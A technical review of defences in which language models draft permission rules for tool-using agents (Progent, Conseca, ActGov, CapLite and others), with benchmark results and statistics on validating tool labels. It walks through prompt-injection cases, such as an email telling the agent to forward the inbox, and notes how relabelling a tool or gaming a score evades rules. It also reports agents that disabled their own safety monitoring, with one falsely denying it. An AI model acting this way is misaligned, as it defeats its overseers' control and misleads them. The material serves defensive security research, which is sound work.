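In Progent, Conseca and ActGov, a language model drafts rules that ordinary code then enforces. The three differ in how much untrusted text the model reads and how late the rules can change.

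| | Progent | Conseca | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the drafting model sees | The user's task, then each tool result | The user's request, trusted context and tool documentation | Tool specifications, sample tasks and records of attacks |
| Form of the rules | Allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments | Allow or forbid a tool, with text patterns for its arguments and a written reason | Conditions over a fixed list of facts about the call, the task and earlier steps |
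| When the rules become final | They can change throughout the task | Before the first action of each task | Before deployment |
| Who reviews them | Whoever approves new permissions | The user, if the developer offers this; auditors can read the log | Administrators |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. A solver finds that the new policy would allow more calls than the old one, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. Progent applies this change automatically because it only removes permissions.

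One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. This may fool the model into proposing a rule that allows send_email. But the solver will classify the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. A deployer can have a person decide whether to approve expansions, or have software refuse or accept all of them. If the software accepts them all, a fooled model can give the agent any permission the attacker wants.

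*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to loosen its limits. The version it describes relied mainly on hand-written policies, which it also calls error-prone. Solver checks and approvals reduce the danger from hostile results, but the approver still has to tell a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. In the Slack example, both proposals come from emails, and only the user's original request shows that Alice's email has authority.

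Conseca avoids this problem by keeping text that an outsider could have written away from the model that drafts the rules. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of Alice asking an agent to answer urgent work emails. The model allows send_email only from Alice, to addresses at her company and with "urgent" in the subject, and it forbids delete_email. Instructions injected into an email cannot change these rules because the model writes them before the agent opens the inbox.

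However, Conseca's model cannot account for permissions that only the data shows are needed. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model has to write the rules without seeing those tasks. Progent can add permissions after the agent has read the email.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, move the drafting to before deployment:

1. A model reads the tool specifications, sample tasks with correct tool calls, and records of attacks. It may use the attack records only to tighten the rules, and may not write a rule for one particular test case.
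2. A solver looks for a combination of facts that the rules would allow but a fixed safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules.
3. The developers test the rules, and the model revises them again in response to failed tasks and successful attacks.
4. Administrators review the result and freeze it.
5. When the agent runs, ordinary code applies the rules. A model supplies only facts that require an understanding of language, such as whether an email address came from the user or from untrusted text.

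Because of the last step, the defence still depends on the model after the rules are frozen. If the model mislabels an attacker's address as coming from the user, a correct rule can still allow the call.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They found that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the policy updates needed approval.

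Zhang and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov, drafted by GPT-5.5 in ten rounds with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro in five rounds without review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
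| ActGov, drafted by two other models without review | 31.7% and 28.3% | 0.7% and 0.4% |
| ActGov, with rules drafted for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |

The choice of drafting model had little effect on security but a large effect on how much work the agent could do. Human review may have helped, but the reviewed policy also had a different drafting model and twice as many rounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of review.

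On AgentDyn, where the tools and tasks were unfamiliar, the AgentDojo rules stopped every attack, but the agent could complete only one task in ten. With rules drafted for AgentDyn, the agent completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 75.5% with rules drafted for AgentDojo. Someone who adds a new server to an ActGov deployment would therefore probably have to draft the rules again.

Even the 60.0% may be too high an estimate for new tasks. Zhang and colleagues divided the attack cases into halves for drafting and testing, but the AgentDyn scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 60, the benchmark's full set. The drafting model had therefore probably seen the user tasks used in testing, paired with other attacks.

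Progent did much better on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn. With Progent protecting the same DeepSeek agent, 0.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The agent completed 81.6% of the unattacked tasks, compared with 87.8% without a defence. Generated rules seem to work best when the user's request reveals most of the calls the agent will need.

Fair comparisons with hand-written policies are scarce. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email. Over five trials, it completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca's generated policies, 12.2 with a hand-written policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 0 with one that blocked every change. Conseca also blocked an injected request to forward security emails when the task did not call for it, while the hand-written policy that blocked only deletion did not. But each hand-written policy applied one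 simple rule to all 20 tasks, and an engineer could have written better ones.

In a larger test, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several defences on 15 mostly small open-weight models. One was CaMeL, in which people write the policies on data movement and the agent's model writes a program that must obey them. Another was Progent, with the agent's own model writing the policy.

| Defence | Who writes the policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 |
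|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | The agent's model | 43.8% | 676 |
| CaMeL | Developers | 24.9% | 20 |

CaMeL's hand-written policies were much more secure, but partly because CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. With one model, 68% of the episodes ended without a program that could run, so the policies don't explain all the failed tasks either.

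Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, compared rules written by language models with reference policies written by security engineers. The policies covered two company assistants, one for human resources and one for security operations, and the models extracted their rules from the assistants' design documents. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' requirements for the first assistant and 19.4% for the second. The models are old, so newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a model can write a tidy policy that omits most of what an engineer would include.

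### Logic, scores and a model with the same facts

In most of these tests, the facts and the rules change together, so it's hard to tell which caused a failure. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, kept the facts constant and varied only the method of deciding. They collected facts about 16 tools, 8 of which were malicious copies of real tools with harmful code behind unchanged descriptions. Three methods then decided whether to reject each tool:

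- Logic rules in answer set programming, a language in which a developer writes conditions and a solver works out what follows from them. One such rule might deny any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network.
- A heuristic program that adds up risk scores and compares them with thresholds.
- A language model, gpt-oss-120b, which reads the facts and written policy instructions.

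Each cell below gives how many of the 8 malicious tools were rejected, then how many of the 8 harmless tools were rejected. Some counts come from the published accuracy figures.

| Evidence behind the facts | Logic rules | Heuristic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Also system calls during a run | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Also effects in a mock environment | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
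| Also source code | 7 and 2 | 8 and 5 | 7 and 2 |

With descriptions alone, none of the three methods could separate harmless tools from malicious ones. The logic rules and the heuristic rejected equal numbers of each, and the language model rejected none. When the facts included the effects of running a tool, all three methods got the same score. Better evidence mattered more than the choice of method, at least in this small test.

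Source code exposed more malicious tools but also made some harmless ones look dangerous. One was a terminal controller, which has to run commands and capture the screen to do its job. The two sets of counts leave out milder restrictions. With all the evidence available, no method admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

Ravindran and Deochake then tested 20 situations in which an agent would use tools for a particular task. In one, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is harmless on its own, but together they could send private records to an outside service. All three methods made the right decision in all 20 situations.

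When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt but kept the facts, its score dropped to 15 out of 20. It allowed one unsafe situation and blocked four safe ones, and the published scores imply that only six were safe. The heuristic also got worse without its rules about combinations of tools, allowing four unsafe sequences. The perfect scores therefore depended on people having written down which combinations were dangerous, and the same people had designed the rules and the situations together.

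Ravindran and Deochake conclude that language models can be useful for interpreting a policy but are "less convincing as standalone security authorities". They want the policy to remain explicit so that people can test and audit it without relying on the model. They also acknowledge that a logic rule can be consistently wrong.

### Fixed verb lists and refusal by default

CapLite goes further and uses no model for labels or rules. It looks at the first verb in a tool's name and the first verb in its description. If both are on a list of reading verbs, such as "get" and "search", it labels the tool read-only. If either is on a list of verbs for effects, such as "send" and "delete", it labels the tool a write tool. CapLite refuses to run any other tool. Its published lists would give these results for the five example tools.

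| Tool | Classification | What the user's request must state |
|---|---|---|
| search_notes | Read-only | Nothing |
| fetch_url | Read-only | The web address |
| send_email | Write | The recipient |
| get_forecast | Read-only | Nothing |
| sync_workspace | Unclassified, so refused | Not applicable |

The last column shows the other half of the design. Before the agent reads any data, its model commits to a list of write calls and cannot add more later. Code then checks each argument that determines whom or what a call affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address. The exact value must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm it. An injected instruction therefore cannot add an email or a new recipient, even if it fully controls the model's output.

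Xu and colleagues compared the verb lists with blind labels for all 74 tools in AgentDojo and found no disagreements. A language model produced the blind labels, but the researchers also checked the tool classes by hand. The classification of arguments was less accurate. Of 79 arguments, 57 matched the labels, 5 were treated more strictly than the labels called for, and 17 were treated less strictly. Those 17 included dates, repeat settings and a file-sharing permission.

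None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded against CapLite. But agents completed only 28.1% of unattacked tasks, less than half the rate without a defence. Blocked calls account for only part of this loss. On eight of the models, removing the final check raised task completion from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded. The most common cause of failure was a bad plan from the small model, often one that omitted a necessary write call. Unanswered requests for confirmation were the main cause of 8% of failures. A stronger model would probably plan better, but Xu and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

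The 74 tools had unusually clear names. CapLite classified all of them, so the experiment did not measure the downside of refusing unfamiliar tools. CapLite's verb lists lack common verbs such as "run", "export", "convert" and "download", so it would refuse many ordinary MCP tools until someone extended the lists. In Yan's test on 120 harder MCP tools, a different keyword method matched the human label for the main action 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a language model. Yan's ten action types are harder to assign than CapLite's two classes, but the result suggests that verbs alone will be less reliable outside AgentDojo.

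CapLite also relies on tool authors being honest, since it treats a tool as read-only if its name and description contain a reading verb. It has no label for private data. It controls who receives an email but not what the agent writes in it, so a confused agent could still include a private note in a message to a recipient the user named.

Still, CapLite's mistakes are easy to predict, because a developer can read the lists and know exactly how it will classify a tool. That is impossible with a language model. Refusing an unknown verb also turns many labelling problems into visible failures, whereas a wrong guess about sync_workspace might go unnoticed.

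### Are generated rules too generous?

A model trained to complete tasks might write rules that leave the agent too much freedom. The instructions it gets for writing the rules can make this more likely. ActGov's prompt, for example, lists preserving the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks as the first objective, ahead of blocking attacks.

Some generated rules are certainly too broad. The written reason for Conseca's published rule on Alice's emails is that the recipient must be one of the work users on the email list, but the rule's pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com". That includes addresses of people who are not on the list and, as printed, even addresses that continue past "@work.com" into a stranger's domain.

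But generated rules are often too strict as well. In Xu and colleagues' test, the Progent policies that let 676 attacks through also blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted during attacks, depending on the model. ActGov's unreviewed policies allowed hardly any attacks but prevented a lot of legitimate work. These results show that models write inaccurate rules, but they don't show that models consistently favour completing the task. No experiment here measured how a model's rules change when its instructions put more weight on finishing the task.

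Code can limit the harm from overly permissive draft policies. Progent's solver identifies any update that adds permissions, and ActGov's solver can reject a policy that breaks a fixed requirement. Neither can detect that the first policy for a task is too broad unless that policy violates a requirement someone has written.

### When the drafter and the agent make the same mistakes

A second layer of defence is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. If the same model runs the agent and writes its guardrail rules, an injected instruction that misdirects the agent may also cause the model to write rules that permit the attack.

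Xu and colleagues found that, within the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, larger models were more likely to follow injected instructions and also wrote Progent policies that let more attacks through. With Qwen3-32B, 278 attacks succeeded without a defence and 132 succeeded with Progent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose slightly, from 33 to 38. Other models did better, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's policies cut successful attacks from 211 to 22. In the researchers' version of Progent, the model updated the policy after every successful call. The researchers do not describe an approval step for policy expansions, so these results may not apply to a deployment that refuses expansions by default.

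Using the same model to write the rules and run the agent may matter less if it drafts the rules before it sees any live untrusted text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote ActGov rules for an agent that also ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro. Only 0.7% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as with rules from GPT-5.5. That is about two successful attacks in 280, too few to show that sharing a model is harmless. But the result suggests that early drafting and the solver's checks can compensate for some shared weaknesses.

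Using a different model is a simple precaution, but both models can make the same mistake if the description of sync_workspace is vague. A run that shows the upload is better evidence than a second opinion based on the same description.

### Letting an agent set its own limits

An agent that can change its own rules can easily get around any rule that blocks its task. It may do so without any hidden goal, because it treats the rule as another obstacle, like a missing file or a broken link.

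In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said excessive persistence might explain the behaviour, but it had no satisfying explanation. The agents were not drafting tool policies, so the cases show only that an agent with access to its own controls may weaken them.

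A model can, however, write a policy without having the power to apply it. An agent's model could propose a rule while other software checks it and a person approves any new permission. Progent works this way if the deployer requires approval, and ActGov prevents all changes once the rules are frozen. Such a design would also have to protect the facts about each tool, because an agent that can relabel sync_workspace as read-only can escape the rule on external sinks without editing the policy. The experiments above do not compare the rules a model writes for itself with those it writes for another agent, so the size of any bias is unknown.

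### People as reviewers

Most of these safeguards eventually rely on a person to read a proposal and approve or reject it. In August 2026, Yan studied how well 113 people who did not work in the software industry do this. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

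One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. A third group set four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
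| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with the screening model was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

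Broad categories explain some of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked an airport ride that the user had requested. But the user had requested none of the actions involving private data, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only unrequested actions, and still only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

The screening model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the tasks required. People then approved almost half of the unrequested ones. The flags support using a model to find questionable calls, but the approvals show that people may still decide wrongly after a correct warning. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

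These participants were ordinary users judging actions in a simulation. Security engineers reviewing a model's draft rules may be more careful, and approving a bad rule has different consequences from approving one purchase. There is little evidence on engineers. In Kholkar and Ahuja's study, security engineers reviewed the generated policies for both assistants, asked for changes and deployed them after minimal edits. The best model had found only about half of the reference requirements for one assistant and a fifth for the other. The engineers may have added the important missing requirements with a few edits, but they may also have overlooked some because nothing in the drafts showed they were missing.

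Fluent explanations can make rules harder to review. The reason attached to Conseca's email rule is clear and sensible, so someone who reads only the reason would probably approve the rule and miss the error in its pattern. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise this risk and rely on experts to check that each reason matches its rule.

Reviewers would probably do better with examples than with explanations. Yan suggests showing users some of the actions a rule would affect before they choose it. For a generated rule, the software could list calls that the rule would newly allow, including unusual ones. Reviewers would notice an email to a stranger whose address contains "@work.com" much more easily in such a list than by reading a text pattern. The same display could show the label behind each decision. A reviewer who saw sync_workspace uploading files under the label "no data role" could then correct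 the label as well as the rule.

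## Testing a set of labels before relying on it

Suppose a company has 1,000 tools, and a model has written a declaration for each one. Someone has to accept or reject the declarations. Reading them is not enough, because nothing in the text shows that a label is missing. The company needs a test, and it should choose the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

### An acceptance test

1. The company writes down what each label means in its own deployment and the highest miss rate it will accept for each data role.
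2. For each role, it draws one random sample from the tools that received the label and another from the tools that did not. The second sample includes tools the model called harmless, because any missing labels will be there.
3. Two people label every sampled tool separately. They do not see the model's labels or reasoning, but they do see the best available evidence, including source code and test runs.
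4. A third person, who also does not know the model's answers, settles disagreements and lists the tools for which the guide gives no clear answer.
5. The company compares the model's labels with the agreed ones, one role at a time. The first sample gives the precision. Recall needs both samples, each weighted by the size of the group it came from.
6. The company accepts the labels for a role only if that role passes. Otherwise it improves the labeller and tests it on a fresh sample.

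People and models should work from the same information when the goal is to compare models. But an acceptance test is meant to find out what the tools actually do. Two people who read only a tool's description would miss an upload it doesn't mention, just as the model would.

Seeing a model's answers first can strongly influence the labels people choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label quotes from community conversations by theme. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers, so engineers labelling tools may be less easily influenced. But MCP-SEC's reviewers also read the model's answers first, which is one reason to doubt its reported 95.8% recall for sensitive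 sources.

People make mistakes too. In the project that *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes, annotators saw a model's answers only after giving their own, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases, the model had found something the annotators had overlooked. A company could add a similar review after step 5. It should also keep the original scores, because the review can correct mistakes only where the model and the people disagree, not where both gave the same wrong label.

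Scoring all roles together can hide a high failure rate in a rare one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the arguments of tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to tools. If a role makes up a share *p* of all cases and the overall failure rate is α, the failure rate within that role can be as high as α/*p*. In the paper's data, arguments that determine a call's target, such as an email's recipient, made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of them to fail. If only 3 tools in 100 are sensitive sources, a labeller with a 1% overall error rate could miss a third of them.

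Repeating a test until the labels pass also gives a misleading result. Legal teams face this problem when software sorts through documents for a court case and lawyers check a sample of the discarded ones. Under one common rule, they accept the result if the sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise continue the search and sample again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this process tends to stop when a lucky sample makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 1% of the tools a model calls harmless are really sensitive sources. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With five attempts, the chance of at least one clean sample is 90%. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and use larger samples if it allows more than one.

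### Why a good score per tool can fail an agent

A recall of 95.8% means that the model misses about 1 sensitive source in 24. If an agent has 20 sensitive sources and the model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one lacks its label is

1 − 0.958²⁰ ≈ 58%

With 5 sensitive sources, the chance that the model misses at least one is 19%, and with 40 it is 82%. For an agent with 20 sensitive sources, the model would need a recall of about 99.7% to reduce that chance to 5%.

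The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model doesn't realise that configuration files often contain passwords, it will probably miss every tool that returns such a file. The table shows how such shared errors change the result for 20 sensitive sources. The average number of missing labels is 0.84 in every row.

| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one missing label | Average number missing when any are |
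|---|---|---|
| Independently for each tool | 58% | 1.5 |
| In five groups of four tools, with each group missed or caught as a whole | 19% | 4.4 |
| For all 20 tools together or none | 4.2% | 20 |

Shared errors make it more likely that an agent has no missing labels, but when they do occur, they affect more tools.

A second model helps less than one might expect, because models share errors with each other too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

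k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

If two labellers each miss 4.2% of sensitive sources and their errors are independent, both will miss the same source 0.18% of the time. With Kohli's correlation, that rises to about 1.7%. Assuming errors are still independent from tool to tool, adding the second labeller would cut the chance of missing at least one of 20 sensitive sources from 58% to 30% with Kohli's correlation, or to 3.5% if the two labellers' errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation for tool labels. Better models may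 not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

How a company combines different models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote would discard a correct warning that only one model gave. Applying a label if any model assigns it is safer for security, but it also adds unnecessary labels.

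### What a sample can prove

Suppose a test includes 300 tools that people identified as sensitive sources, and the model labels all 300 correctly. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A perfect score on fewer tools would only support a higher limit.

| Sensitive sources tested | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
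|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Even with a 1% miss rate, an agent with 20 sensitive sources would have an 18% chance of at least one missing label if errors were independent. To show that recall is at least 99.7%, the company would need to test about 1,000 sensitive sources without a miss.

A rule that allows no misses needs the smallest sample, but one mistake by the human labellers can make a good model fail. Lewis and colleagues calculate that finding 14 out of 14 relevant items is enough to show a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence, and so is finding 45 out of 50. The larger sample requires more labelling but allows up to five misses.

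Finding 300 sensitive sources is often the hardest part. MCP-SEC's live runs confirmed 406 among 12,230 tools. At that rate, people would have to label about 9,000 randomly chosen tools to find 300. The true share is probably higher, because many tools did not run. A company with 1,000 tools may not have 300 sensitive sources.

The company can still check the tools that did not get the label. Suppose the model correctly identifies 100 sensitive sources and leaves 890 tools without that label. People check 300 of the 890 at random and find no mistakes. If 8 sensitive sources were hidden in the group, the sample would miss all of them only about 4% of the time, so the company can be 95% confident that there are no more than 7. But with 7 missing labels, recall would be 93%, and finding no mistakes in the sample doesn't rule that out.

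*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a real example of a low miss rate in a large group. A scanner searched 248,817 files from MCP servers for security problems. Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in 2 of them (1.7%). If those 120 files were typical, about 4,000 unflagged files would contain a problem. By comparison, the scanner reported 4,719 findings in total, many of them false alarms.

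For very rare roles, no reasonable sample will be large enough. None of Rahman and colleagues' calibration sets had more than 22 examples of arguments containing credentials. With *n* examples, the lowest failure rate their method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), or 4.3% for 22 examples, so they combined credentials with other high-risk arguments. A company with few sensitive sources could do the same, but the combined score might again hide errors on the rare role. Checking every tool by hand would be safer.

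### What each precaution costs

MCP-SEC's reviewers spent an average of 21 seconds on each tool, with simple tools taking about 10 seconds and complex ones 50 to 60. At the average rate, one person could review 1,000 tools in 5.8 hours, or in 14 to 17 hours if all the tools were complex. Having a second person review every tool would double the total hours.

Those reviewers were checking a model's answer, but reviewing without seeing the answer need not take longer. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Reading source code would take much longer. At five minutes a tool, 1,000 tools would take 83 hours.

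A company can combine several precautions. The time estimates below assume 100 "unsure" answers and 150 disagreements between models, each taking a minute to settle. The last row assumes the model labels 54% of the tools harmless, as it did in MCP-SEC.

| Precaution | What it catches | Cost for 1,000 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Treat unknown tools as sensitive and external | Every missing label for those two roles on an unknown tool | No review time, but more blocked tasks and requests for approval |
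| Let the model answer "unsure" | Mistakes the model can anticipate | 1.7 hours |
| Send disagreements between two models to a person | Mistakes that only one model makes | 2.5 hours, plus the second model's fees |
| Review every "harmless" label | Any missing label the reviewer notices | 3.2 hours |

Treating unknown tools as sensitive and external works best when an agent has only one or two of them. Suppose a new unit converter has no declaration. Once the agent uses it, a strict confidentiality policy will treat the whole conversation as secret and require approval for an email to an outsider. The policy will also require approval to use the converter after the agent has read a private note. With twenty such tools, users would probably start approving requests without reading them. The default should therefore be temporary, and a person or model should label the most frequently used tools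 first.

Letting the model answer "unsure" helps only if it does so when its label is likely to be wrong. Yan's labeller rarely gave low-confidence answers, so sending those to users caught few of its mistakes. A higher confidence threshold would catch more mistakes but send more tools to users.

Having a person review the labels on which the two models disagree can catch mistakes that one model makes confidently. With the correlation in the example above, the first model would miss 42 of every 1,000 sensitive sources. The second would identify about 25 of those, which a person could then correct, but both models would miss the other 17. The software should apply the stricter label until the person decides, so that a delay does not leave private data unprotected.

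Of these precautions, only reviewing every "harmless" label can catch a mistake that both models make with confidence. For 1,000 tools, this review would take one person about 3.2 hours, while having two people label a random sample of 300 at the same speed would take 3.5 hours. Reviewing all the "harmless" labels therefore makes more sense than sampling for a collection of this size. Sampling saves time when there are tens of thousands of tools. An agent with 40 tools needs no sampling, because one person could check them all in about 40 minutes even if every tool were complex.

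Review is still imperfect, since people often accept a model's judgement too readily. If reviewers found four of every five missing labels, recall would rise from 95.8% to about 99.2%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one missing label among 20 sensitive sources would fall from 58% to 16%.

### Calibrating the threshold, and what Sightline guarantees

A company can use labelled examples to decide when a model's answer needs review. Suppose the model scores each tool by how likely it is to be a sensitive source, and the company has scores for 99 known sensitive sources. The company uses the lowest of these scores as a threshold. It labels tools that score below the threshold "not sensitive", and either labels the rest "sensitive" or sends them to a reviewer. If a new sensitive source comes from the same population as the 99, each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be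 the lowest, so the new source has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold.

This method is a form of conformal prediction. It works even if the scores are poor, but the threshold may then be so low that hardly any tools fall below it, and people have to review almost everything.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, apply the method to a different problem, label creep. Instead of assuming that everything in a model's prompt affected the output, Sightline estimates which inputs actually did, in four steps:

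1. An open model processes the recorded prompt and output once. If the original model is closed, a different open model can do this.
2. Sightline measures how much attention the model paid to each input while producing the output. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one part of a text to another.
3. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score for each input.
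4. If an input scores below the calibrated threshold, the software drops that input's labels from the output.

With the limit set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that had affected the output. It correctly dropped 44% to 66% of those that had not, depending on the model. In a test on AgentDojo with a 5% limit, it removed half of the label creep for an agent running on Qwen3-8B, and an integrity policy still stopped all 34 attack calls. By the same calculation as for tool labels, the failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

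The guarantee covers the average miss rate across the places where programs call a language model, so the rate for a particular program or call could be higher than 1%. It holds only if new calls are statistically interchangeable with the ones used for calibration, and an attacker could break that condition by designing text to get a low score. The standard of correctness also comes from other language models, since an input counted as affecting the output if at least two of three models judged that it did after discussion.

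Sightline does not check tool declarations. If search_notes lacks the "sensitive source" label, the user's passwords enter the conversation as public data. Even if Sightline accurately tracks the passwords into the next call, it has no secrecy label to preserve.

A company could calibrate tool labels in the same way, although nobody appears to have published a test of this. Labels for tools on the same server often share mistakes, so the company should draw one sensitive source from each server. Xu and colleagues similarly drew one example from each group of related software projects. The guarantee would cover new tools similar to those in the sample, but not tools whose authors had adjusted the descriptions to fool the labeller.

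### When to label a tool again

An accepted declaration applies to one version of a tool in one deployment. The following events should trigger a new check.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tool's name, description, schema or annotations change | Label the tool again |
| The tool's code or one of its libraries changes | Label it again, using the new code and a new test run |
| The server moves to another host | Treat all its tools as unknown until someone has checked them |
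| A repeated test call has a different effect | Find the cause, then check the labels |
| The tool gets new credentials, folders or users | Check its data roles |
| Another tool starts writing to the data it reads | Check whether its output is still trusted |
| Someone finds a wrong label | Check similar tools and the rest of the server |
| The labelling model, prompt or guide changes | Repeat the acceptance test |
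| A set period passes | Check all tools for changes that nobody noticed |

New definitions should be compared with the approved version, not just the previous one. *MCP-38* warns that a tool's author can make a series of small changes that each look harmless but together make the tool dangerous.

MCP servers and their tools often change. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official MCP Registry had changed their description, software packages or address. A different host now runs the remote service for 370 of them under the same registry name, and MCP does not alert clients that have already installed them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of servers' initial tools by the latest versions. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a company has to keep its own copies to detect changes.

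Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already in the registry. Most of the servers whose descriptions later changed had never changed them before. Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue.

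This need not take much time. Bharti counted about two changes a day per 1,000 servers to the short server descriptions in the registry. Tool definitions may change more often, but if they changed at that rate, a reviewer who spent a minute on each change would need about an hour a month for a collection of 1,000 tools.

Fingerprints cannot detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls over 77 days and found seven tools whose behaviour had drifted, although the pinned version showed no change. In a simulated attack where a server changed after approval, checking tools at the time of use reduced incorrect results from 6.3% to 1.7% of the calls with a known correct answer. Repeated calls can also raise false alarms. One tool that lists the folders it may access gave a different answer because the test computer had changed, not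 the server.
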